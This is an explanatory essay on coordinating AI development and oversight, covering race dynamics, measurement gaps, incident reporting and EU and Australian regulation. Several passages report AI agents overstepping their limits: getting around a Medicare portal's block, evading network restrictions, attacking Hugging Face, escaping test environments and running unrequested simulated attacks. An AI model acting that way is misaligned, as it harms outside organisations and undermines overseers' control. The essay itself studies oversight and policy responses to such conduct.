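Developers can fail to prevent harm even if they are not competing and all want what is best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why. Suppose that several developers could each publish the same dangerous model, and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each developer judges the matter independently and has a probability p of wrongly deciding to publish. One developer holds back with probability 1 − p, and all n of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one publishes is therefore:

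1 − (1 − p)^n

If each developer independently has a 5% chance of judging wrongly, the chance that at least one does is 40% for 10 developers and 92% for 50. The decision rests with whoever is most optimistic. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but Thomas Austin, a landowner, did so in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

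The calculation depends on the developers' mistakes being independent. If they all rely on the same faulty safety test, they will tend to be wrong together, and if their mistakes always coincided, the chance that anyone publishes would stay at 5% however many developers there were. Similar judgement therefore helps here, although similar failures were a serious problem for the ten firms that screened files with the same model. Real developers read many of the same papers and use some of the same tests, so the chance that at least one of ten publishes would probably be between 5% and 40%.

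Other simplifications make the danger look too small. If nine developers each have a 5% chance of publishing by mistake and a tenth has a 50% chance, the probability that somebody publishes is 68%. Developers can also change their minds. If ten developers each have a 5% chance of publishing by mistake and decide again independently every year, the probability that somebody publishes reaches 92% after five years.

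The problem is worst when nobody can reverse the decision, as when a company publishes a model's weights.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position could share their reasoning, hold a vote or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one of their examples, someone who is the only person able to act should do so if the estimated benefit is above zero. If two people could act, each should do so only if their estimate is more than 0.54 times the typical error, and if four could, only if it is more than the typical error. But choosing the right threshold requires knowing roughly how many others face the same choice, and someone who modifies an open model at home has no way to find out.

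Voluntary restraint has worked in science. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research that combined DNA from different organisms. The moratorium held until a conference in February 1975, where they settled on safety guidelines. A few frontier developers could make a similar agreement, but millions of people use and modify open models, which is too many to negotiate one together.

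National laws have a similar limit. If each country decides for itself whether to allow a dangerous release, the most optimistic government may allow it for everyone. Requiring every authority to agree creates the opposite problem. If ten regulators must all approve a beneficial model, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the model has about a 40% chance of being blocked.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, objects that history does not support a general rule against acting alone. It relies partly on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues, who wrote that it is not at all clear whether such a rule would have done more good than harm. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought this was wrong. They also suggest that people may remember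 the successes of lone rebels better than their failures. The objection is a good reason to protect whistleblowers and unpopular research, but it is weaker when a mistake could do enormous, irreversible damage.

### Costs that fall on other people

*The IAEA Solution*, an analysis of technological competition between great powers, points out that new technologies often bring private benefits and widely spread risks. As a hypothetical example, suppose that delaying a model for three months would cost its developer $100 million and prevent $1 billion in expected harm to the world. The world would gain from the delay, but if the developer would bear only 2% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, delaying would save it only $20 million. The developer therefore has a financial reason to release the model on time.

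Now suppose that rivals have similar models ready and would cause 95% of the same harm anyway. The delay then prevents only $50 million of harm, so it costs more than it saves, even for a developer that cares about strangers' losses as much as its own. A law that makes a developer pay for the harm it causes would be enough if only that developer had such a model, but if rivals have one too, the law must also cover them.

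The race model gives a similar result once it allows for harm by the losers. In the basic version, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended it so that both sides' precautions affect the overall risk. This is closer to AI, where companies behind the leader still run powerful systems. Each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. If both sides' precautions count equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither side knows its own capability, each side's safety can fall to 55% of its level in the basic version.

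In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI development is a social dilemma, in which each participant does better by continuing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone held back. Game theorists have shown that cooperation can survive in a social dilemma if the participants are patient, expect to keep dealing with one another and can see what the others do. Dasdan thinks AI development does not meet these conditions. That may be too pessimistic for the few companies at the frontier, which compete repeatedly and expect to go on doing so. Seeing what the others do is harder for them, because one company cannot easily check what another is training or using internally.

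Money already committed also makes stopping more expensive. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of those commitments run for years, and the company presumably needs to keep selling better models to pay for them. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer.

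### Many hands

A developer would bear more of the consequences of harm if others could hold it responsible, but assigning responsibility becomes harder as more people contribute to the harm. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. His *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) is about governments, where many officials shape a policy in different ways. Thompson thought that blaming whoever is in charge, or blaming everyone together, distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person had helped to cause and whether they had acted willingly.

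In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum, a scholar of ethics and technology, applied the idea of many hands to computing. She identified three other barriers to accountability. Programmers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer as though it had made a moral choice, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) extends her analysis to machine learning.

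Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly refuses loans. The developer of the original model published a warning about its weaknesses, but an intermediate firm adapted the model and left the warning out of a shorter description. The bank then bought the product, which had passed the usual tests. All three can truthfully say that others contributed. Thompson's questions still help assign responsibility, because the intermediate firm chose to omit the warning and the bank could have tested the system on its own past applicants.

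Philosophers sometimes conclude from such cases that a group can be responsible for something even when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, consider this conclusion hasty. They seem right about supply chains like the bank's, where several people are usually responsible for different parts of the failure.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the harm comes from many similar choices. Suppose ten banks all choose the same model because it is the most accurate one available, and all of them turn away the same good customers. Each bank chose sensibly, and if any one of them had chosen differently, it would have helped only a little. If we blamed all ten, none of them would learn what it should have done.

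Responsibility can become unclear even inside one company. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from its agents in May 2026, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, the month the agents attacked Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that different people now have the ability to build AI systems, the ability to check them and the authority to stop them, with nothing connecting these roles.

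### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped the pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The race model predicts something similar. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to complete safety, so a developer with a small lead takes few precautions. However, Anthropic did not abandon its other precautions.

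Six months later, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work without waiting for competitors. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt to one kind of training for its latest models and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which restarted on 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

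OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the decision to an agent that evaded network restrictions during a training run. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

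These pauses are evidence against the strongest claims about racing. Dasdan wrote in December 2025 that voluntary pauses "fail to materialize". Rosenbacke and colleagues report that by September 2026, the heads of the largest laboratories were calling for a joint slowdown and saying that none of them could slow down alone. A company that would rather not stop has an interest in believing this, and OpenAI had just shown that a leading developer could stop some of its work for at least two weeks.

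But the pauses do not show that developers will limit combined effects. They followed incidents in which investigators could trace the damage to a particular company's agents, so that company faced much of the embarrassment and legal risk. Nobody can trace a combined effect to one company. None of these pauses was a response to the similarity of competing models, for example, or to the loss of safety information when people modify open models. The pauses were also partial, and the companies themselves decided what to stop and when to resume.

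### The case for leaving researchers alone

All four obstacles would matter less if independent researchers already coordinated well enough. Michael Polanyi (1962), a chemist who became a philosopher, argued in *The Republic of Science* that they do, and that central direction would bring scientific progress almost to a standstill. He compared science to a giant jigsaw puzzle. Helpers who each take a share of the pieces and work separately will achieve little, because few of the pieces in one share fit together. If they work on the same puzzle in sight of one another, each can respond whenever somebody adds a piece. A supervisor who gave all the orders would limit the group to what one person could work out.

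In Polanyi's account, scientists do the same when they choose their next problem based on published results. In 1945, a British funding body tried to improve on this by asking the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, to list subjects that universities were neglecting. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. The final recommendations had almost no effect on the universities.

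Polanyi also recalled that on a radio programme in January 1945, neither he nor the philosopher Bertrand Russell could think of a practical use for Einstein's theory of relativity. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Polanyi took this to show that nobody can steer research towards useful results, because nobody can predict them.

Much of this applies to open AI research. Test makers have kept more of their questions private without a central authority telling them to. Researchers who study monoculture have corrected one another's measurements, and Raghavan has corrected his own earlier fears. An official who assigned topics to thousands of AI researchers would very likely do worse.

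The argument is much weaker for frontier companies. Polanyi's helpers coordinate because they can all see the puzzle, and he excluded industrial and government laboratories from his argument. Companies now build almost all of the leading AI models, and they keep many of their methods secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that American physicists at first published important results on nuclear fission, but began to conceal their work around 1940, when an atomic bomb came to seem achievable. The open exchange that Polanyi relied on may therefore break down just as a technology becomes dangerous.

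Researchers also learn little from published results about harm to outsiders. In Polanyi's account, scientists respond to what their colleagues find plausible, important and original. Márta Fehér, writing on his philosophy, explains that he saw pure science as a search for truth without regard to social consequences, and applied science as a separate activity with practical aims. AI research is harder to separate in this way, because the same paper can advance a theory and, within months, improve a product that millions of people use. In the story about relativity, Polanyi and Russell could not foresee the bomb, so scientists left to themselves cannot be expected to foresee the damage their work may do.

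Polanyi's republic of science also had authorities. Referees decided which papers a journal would print, and senior scientists decided who got university posts. But anyone can upload a modified model to Hugging Face without a referee's approval.

Polanyi objected above all to directing research. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote. An authority can delay a dangerous release, or tell developers about a fault in a model they all use, without choosing anyone's research problems. A badly designed authority could still damage science in the way he feared, especially if it required permission for ordinary experiments.

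His argument and the race models have conflicting implications for secrecy. Researchers need to see one another's results to coordinate, but close competitors may take more risks when they learn how close they are. Developers could reduce this conflict by publishing their failures and safeguards but sharing capability comparisons only with an overseer that does not compete with them. Some conflict would remain, because a detailed account of how an agent escaped from a test also shows rivals how capable that agent is.

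## What can anyone see of AI development as a whole?

An overseer that received confidential comparisons from every frontier developer would know more than anyone does now, but it would still lack much of what it needed. An overall view has to cover six things. Compute and spending indicate who could train the next frontier model and roughly when. Capability tests indicate what existing models can do. Records of how models spread help trace where a flaw or missing safeguard has ended up, and records of shared suppliers help predict which firms would fail together. Incident reports cover what has already gone wrong. The last is the share of AI research done by AI, because a large share could make everything else change faster.

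Nobody collects all six in one place, though several organisations collect parts of them.

### Who measures what

Epoch AI tracks large data centres as well as notable models. It also combines the results of many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that people can compare models evaluated on different tests. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for the company's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

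METR measures a model's capability by how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, analysed METR's results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). It used a stricter standard of 80% success and found that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling about every 4.2 months.

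AISI can also run tests that the public cannot. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that AISI tested Astra before release with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a simulated attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that draws on news reports. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which are independent of governments and developers, keep their own catalogues.

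| Quantity | Who measures it now | Coverage | Independent of developers? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and spending | Epoch AI; companies' own accounts | Known large sites and listed companies | Epoch AI is; the accounts are not | Accounts come quarterly; the survey of 500 supercomputers dates from March 2025 |
| Capabilities | Epoch AI, METR, AISI | Most leading released models and a few unreleased ones | Yes, but early access depends on developers | Weeks to months |
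| Spread of models and their descendants | Hugging Face; academic researchers | Public models whose makers recorded the parent | The researchers are | Download counts are current; family trees appear in occasional studies |
| Dependence on shared suppliers | Nobody regularly | Good for chips, poor for which firms use which model | Mostly | No schedule |
| Incidents | OECD, AI Incident Database, AIAAIC | Incidents that become public | Yes | Soon after publicity, which may be months after the event |
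| AI's share of AI research | Anthropic and OpenAI, each for itself | One company at a time | No | Whenever the company publishes |

Stanford HAI gathers many of these figures into its annual *AI Index Report*, which is useful for tracking long-term trends but too slow to provide early warning.

Some of these organisations use data from others, so there are fewer independent measurements than organisations. AISI's doubling time comes from a new analysis of METR's data, and Stanford HAI's model counts draw on Epoch AI's list. Several reports can therefore agree because they share a dataset, and a mistake in that dataset would affect all of them.

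Tests also become less useful as models improve. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours with its current set of tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview has already reached that limit. When Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, FrontierMath Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated, meaning that the leading models' scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish between them.

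An overseer could keep replacing its tests, but each replacement would break the series of results that makes a trend visible. Statisticians revising a price index deal with this by running the old and new versions side by side for a while, and testers could do the same. This takes money and planning, and the old test must still work when the new one is ready.

Outsiders can also rarely tell whether a model scored well because test questions were in its training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

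### What stays hidden

The transparency index grades companies that make foundation models, which are large general models that people can adapt to many tasks. It uses 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company either discloses or does not. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. That year, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

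The fall is partly due to stricter grading. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the research centre behind the project, explains that the 2025 edition changed its indicators and made several of them harder to meet. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the training compute of its main model in 2024 and withheld it in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

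A developer can publish a model's weights and still disclose little about how it made the model. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba release open-weight models but scored only 32 and 26. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and design.

Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use their models after release. These gaps make combined effects harder to study. Without usage data, for example, an outsider cannot work out how many banks or hospitals depend on the same model.

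Outsiders can estimate training compute from the hardware. They multiply the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the length of the training run and the fraction of full speed that the chips actually achieved. Take a hypothetical developer with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. If the run lasted 60 days at 25% of full speed, the total is:

100,000 × 10^15 × 5.18 million seconds × 0.25 ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 operations

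If it lasted 120 days at 50%, the total is:

100,000 × 10^15 × 10.37 million seconds × 0.50 ≈ 5.2 × 10^26 operations

The two answers differ by a factor of four even though the number of chips is known exactly, which it usually is not. An estimate this rough can distinguish a frontier model from a university project, but it would not settle whether a closed model had crossed a legal limit of, say, 3 × 10^26.

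Internal deployment is harder to estimate, because most trackers start when a developer releases or announces something. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official had heard of it. It recommends that governments protect employees who raise concerns and require developers to report capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles. It also recommends that governments watch the automation of AI research especially closely, so that they can intervene before AI systems can do that research themselves.

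For now, each laboratory measures research automation in its own way. Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. The index is the share of the company's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads", meaning Claude directs the work under human supervision. Anthropic put the share at less than 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August.

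Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to rate the work, so the raters may share blind spots with the system they were rating. Nobody outside the company has access to all the underlying work. The choice of measure matters too. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's programs in May. That figure and the 26% could both be right, since a model can write most of the code while people still decide what to build. But a regulator who saw only the 80% would probably be more alarmed than one who saw only the 26%.

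OpenAI uses a threshold instead of a percentage. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security (2026), a trade publication, added that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's milestone can't be converted into Anthropic's percentage, so nobody can add the two together or say which company has automated more of its research.

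Independent checks are possible on a small scale. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are far too few to judge a whole company's research. It would be more useful if all frontier developers used one definition and let outsiders rate a random sample of the work.

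### How one breach came to light

OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website is an unusually well-documented example of how slowly information can travel. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

An internal OpenAI agent, running without some of the safeguards that public models have, was researching spending on medicines. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then tried a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the block. This happened on 18 June 2026 in the United States, which was 19 June in Australia.

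| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
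| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of it | 92 |

Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates the discovery of the breach to 11 August, a day earlier than the internal record. OpenAI found it while reviewing billions of training and test runs after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The company stayed silent for another month, which it said it spent "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its email then went to a public address for reporting security flaws, which staff checked once a day.

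The damage was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records. The delay is more worrying, because the same chain of people would presumably have handled a serious breach. The government also had to rely heavily on companies' searches of their own records. Anthropic told a parliamentary committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation logs and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

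The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, ordered a Rapid Review. In November 2026 his government accepted all 18 of its recommendations but did not publish its findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendations that matter most for an overall view. The third is that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, including cases where a system misbehaves without breaking into anything. The fourth is that it explore ways to encourage prompt reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for those who disclose them.

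The eighth recommendation is to consider criminal penalties for serious breaches of regulation, and a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that develops a harmful model without taking reasonable steps to stop the harm. According to Infobae, the recommendations also include better sharing of information about AI incidents.

A reporting deadline would have solved only part of the Medicare problem. Requiring OpenAI to report within 48 hours of recording the breach would have shortened the government's 83-day wait by about 27 days, or a third. Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew that anything had happened, and a duty to report has no effect until the company notices the incident.

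Faster detection seems possible. According to Infobae, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in an unexpected way. Kwon said this allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours.

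The recommendations on reporting and criminal law may conflict. A company that fears prosecution has a reason not to report a near miss, or not to look for one. But a "failure to prevent" offence could make it look harder, if courts decide that reasonable steps include monitoring. The outcome probably depends on how the law treats information that companies volunteer. Australia already has "limited use" protections, which restrict how the authorities can use such information against the company that provided it. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that a parliamentary committee wanted to extend these protections to frontier AI companies. The government's announcement of its plans for a new law and regulator did not mention the extension.

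Compulsory incident reports could reveal some combined effects, such as failures at several developers that share a contractor, and whoever received the reports could warn the contractor's other customers. The reports would help much less with monoculture or accumulation, which may produce no incident until very late.

Collecting reports also creates a security risk. OpenAI explained in its email that anyone could make the server carry out instructions through its public interface, without a password, and Services Australia took five days to confirm the flaw. Anyone who obtained a database of such reports from every country would have a list of systems they could break into. The usual precautions would help, such as delaying publication until the owner has fixed the flaw and giving most users only counts and categories. But people looking for patterns across companies need the details, so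 some office would have to hold them, and they could be stolen.

### Proposals for a body that watches

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) propose that governments do much of this work themselves. They define measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and monitoring as repeating the measurement over time. A single measurement might show that AI is good at finding weaknesses in software. Monitoring could show that AI tools for attack are improving faster than those for defence, which would be a reason to put more money into defence.

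Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to monitor both the AI systems already in use and the capabilities coming out of research. Their best example is face recognition. In 2018 a project called Gender Shades found that several companies' systems performed inconsistently across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its system in response. A year later NIST, the US standards agency, tested more than a hundred face-recognition systems and found large differences between demographic groups. They argued that governments should run such tests continuously, because companies keep updating their products.

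The NIST study is also a good model for finding combined effects, because giving more than a hundred systems the same test can show whether they fail on the same people.

Whittlestone and Clark thought governments should set the goals and keep the core data, and could hire universities or companies for specialised work. This would give officials technical skill and make them less dependent on others for information. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did not do this, private companies would fund measurements that suited their own commercial interests. The measurement of research automation has roughly followed that prediction. Anthropic, where Clark already worked when he co-wrote the paper, publishes the most prominent index. That index may still be honest and useful, but a government with no measurements of its own has little to compare it with.

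The method has held up less well. Whittlestone and Clark expected governments to study products that any customer could buy, without privileged access to company information, although they allowed for confidential exchanges about security threats. They suggested estimating compute from research papers, which was more reasonable when developers published more. An official who tested every AI product on sale in June 2026 would not have found the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, because OpenAI was not selling it.

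Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, also rely mainly on public sources, but they want to detect AI systems that are operating outside human control. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and arms control, and identified 12 kinds of evidence that investigators could look for. They give priority to three methods:

- Investigators collect conversations that users have posted online and search them for signs of deception or disobedience. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, has documented hundreds of incidents this way.
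- They examine internet records for signs that a system is making unexpected connections or copying itself to other machines. They also watch for traffic to the few cloud companies that run most frontier models.
- They compare what a system tells its operators with what it actually does.

Bollinger and colleagues themselves rate the second method, detecting unexpected connections, as low in feasibility unless a regulator can obtain private data. The method has the most obvious appeal because an agent that depends on a frontier model has to contact that model at every step. But a developer that runs its own model on its own machines need not send anything through another cloud company, and someone running an open-weight model at home may produce no outside traffic.

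According to the paper, methods that rely on public sources cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Nobody had validated its framework against a real case, because nobody had confirmed one. The paper is dated 23 June 2026, less than a week after OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal, and the public did not hear of the break-in until September. Investigators already using all three methods would probably have missed it, since the best evidence was in OpenAI's logs and on a government server.

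The proposed monitoring body would be a federation of groups in different countries, independent of any one government and of the developers. This independence would protect it from a company that wanted to hide bad news. Philanthropists could fund it at first, and national AI safety institutes would help it obtain data that is not public. Charitable funding would give it no legal powers, so it would have to ask for most of the information it needed.

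*The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, proposes a broader plan for an observatory with six functions. Its model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. Scientists nominated by member organisations would do most of the observatory's work.

It would keep a global database of incidents in a standard format, recording the purpose of each system involved and how its developer trained and tested it. This would improve on today's databases, which depend largely on what becomes public. But the proposal's own example is AI that helps someone create a dangerous pathogen, and an entry detailed enough to prevent a repeat might also help someone attempt one.

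It would register the AI systems with the largest effects, judged by how many people they affect, how many hours people spend with them and how much is at stake. Ideally, it would also set rules for outside access to the models. If each entry named the underlying model and its suppliers, the register could show who depends on whom, which is the largest gap in present knowledge. But its criteria could miss internal deployment. A model used by only a few hundred researchers might rank low even if it was speeding up the development of every later model.

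The observatory's third task would be to collect basic facts about AI, such as spending, locations and uses. Epoch AI and Stanford HAI already do much of this, but they cannot compel companies to supply missing data. Working groups would also study AI's effects on areas such as jobs, education, media and health care, and publish measures of both benefit and harm. This might be the best defence against accumulation, because someone would track the same indicators every year.

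The last two functions are advice and debate. The observatory would draft model laws that countries could adapt, and publish an annual report with forecasts for the next two or three years. The UN's scientific panel and the *International AI Safety Report* now provide some of this reporting. Mulgan and colleagues knew that an annual report alone would be too slow, so they also wanted quick assessments of new developments, contributions from thousands of scientists and citizens, and a channel for whistleblowers.

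They expected the observatory to have difficulty establishing its legitimacy. It would have to persuade the United States, China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and India that it was useful, and persuade large companies that they could not control the agenda for long. To make this easier, it would concentrate on facts and leave decisions to governments. A body with no power to give orders is less threatening to join, but developers can also refuse its requests more easily.

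Even complete information would not oblige anyone to act. The IPCC has informed governments for decades, and global greenhouse gas emissions are much higher than when it began. IBM's response to Gender Shades suggests that publicity can work without legal force, but that case involved a specific fault that one company could fix. The transparency index is less encouraging. Among the six companies graded in every edition, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to the bottom two by 2025, and no regulator was in place to ask them why. An observatory could likewise tell ten banks that they all depend on the same faulty model, and each could decide to wait for the others to switch.

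## Which public authorities oversee AI now, and does any look at the whole?

As of December 2026, no public authority has both a view of AI development as a whole and the powers to demand the information it lacks and act on the combined effects of separate research efforts. The European Commission comes closest, because it can demand information from every major developer that offers models in Europe. But its powers to restrict models and impose fines apply to one company at a time. The US government has forced a leading developer to take models offline, but it relies mostly on voluntary cooperation to learn what frontier models can do.

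### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act mostly regulates particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces a separate part on general-purpose models. That part's strictest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", a term lawmakers borrowed from finance and narrowed.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) divides the Act's definition of systemic risk into three parts. The risk must be significant, for example to health, security or fundamental rights, and must affect the EU market. It must be able to spread at scale through the products that other firms build on the model. It must also be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

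The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The hypothetical developer with 100,000 chips, running them at 25% of full speed, would pass that threshold in less than five days. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific advisers. To decide, it considers other criteria, including how many businesses and people use the model.

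These duties mostly don't apply to people who modify models. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the compute used in the original training. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that threshold is 10^25 operations, and removing the model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

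Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets out the details. It names four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must look for other systemic risks too, but Hacker and colleagues doubt that risks outside the four will get much attention.

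The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate a model, and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

So far the Commission has only asked questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the office sent these to the largest companies, asking how they used outside experts to test models and how they monitored models after release. On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' attacks on other organisations. The replies arrived on 24 November, according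 to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. But a Commission spokesperson quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* confirmed only that officials had sent requests and were assessing the replies.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these attacks. The agents were still in testing, and the Act exempts some research before a product reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market.

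This interpretation would let the Commission investigate the Hugging Face attack, but it would leave internal deployment largely unsupervised until something went wrong. The Commission could argue for broader authority, because Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that come from developing a model as well as from selling it. If courts accept that argument, the AI Office could examine a developer's precautions before an escape.

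### What the AI Office can see

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in November that companies did report incidents, but that the Commission had no overall view of them and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

The Commission has started to build a wider picture. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a "stocktaking" of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research that the AI Office presented to an advisory forum on 16 November. Representatives of the member states discussed a technological stocktaking two days later. An overall view also needs to cover compute and spending, the spread of modified models, and dependence on shared suppliers.

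The AI Office may already have some of the missing information. It has asked the largest developers how they use outside testers, and under its ordinary power to request information it could compare their answers to find out how many rely on the same firm. That would have been useful to know before OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had trouble in tests that involved Irregular.

It would still have to trust much of what companies report. Uuk summarises an open letter in which several civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results.

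### A narrow idea of systemic risk

Hacker and colleagues object that the AI Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, while in finance the term concerns how failures spread between institutions. A weaker model that thousands of hospitals rely on could do more damage than a stronger one with few users.

Hacker and colleagues conclude that a risk is "specific" to advanced capabilities if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models. They would prefer a broader rule, but think this interpretation fits the law best. Hardly anything would qualify if the risk had to be absent from lesser models, since older models can also help hackers or spread disinformation, and almost everything would qualify if it only had to be present in advanced ones.

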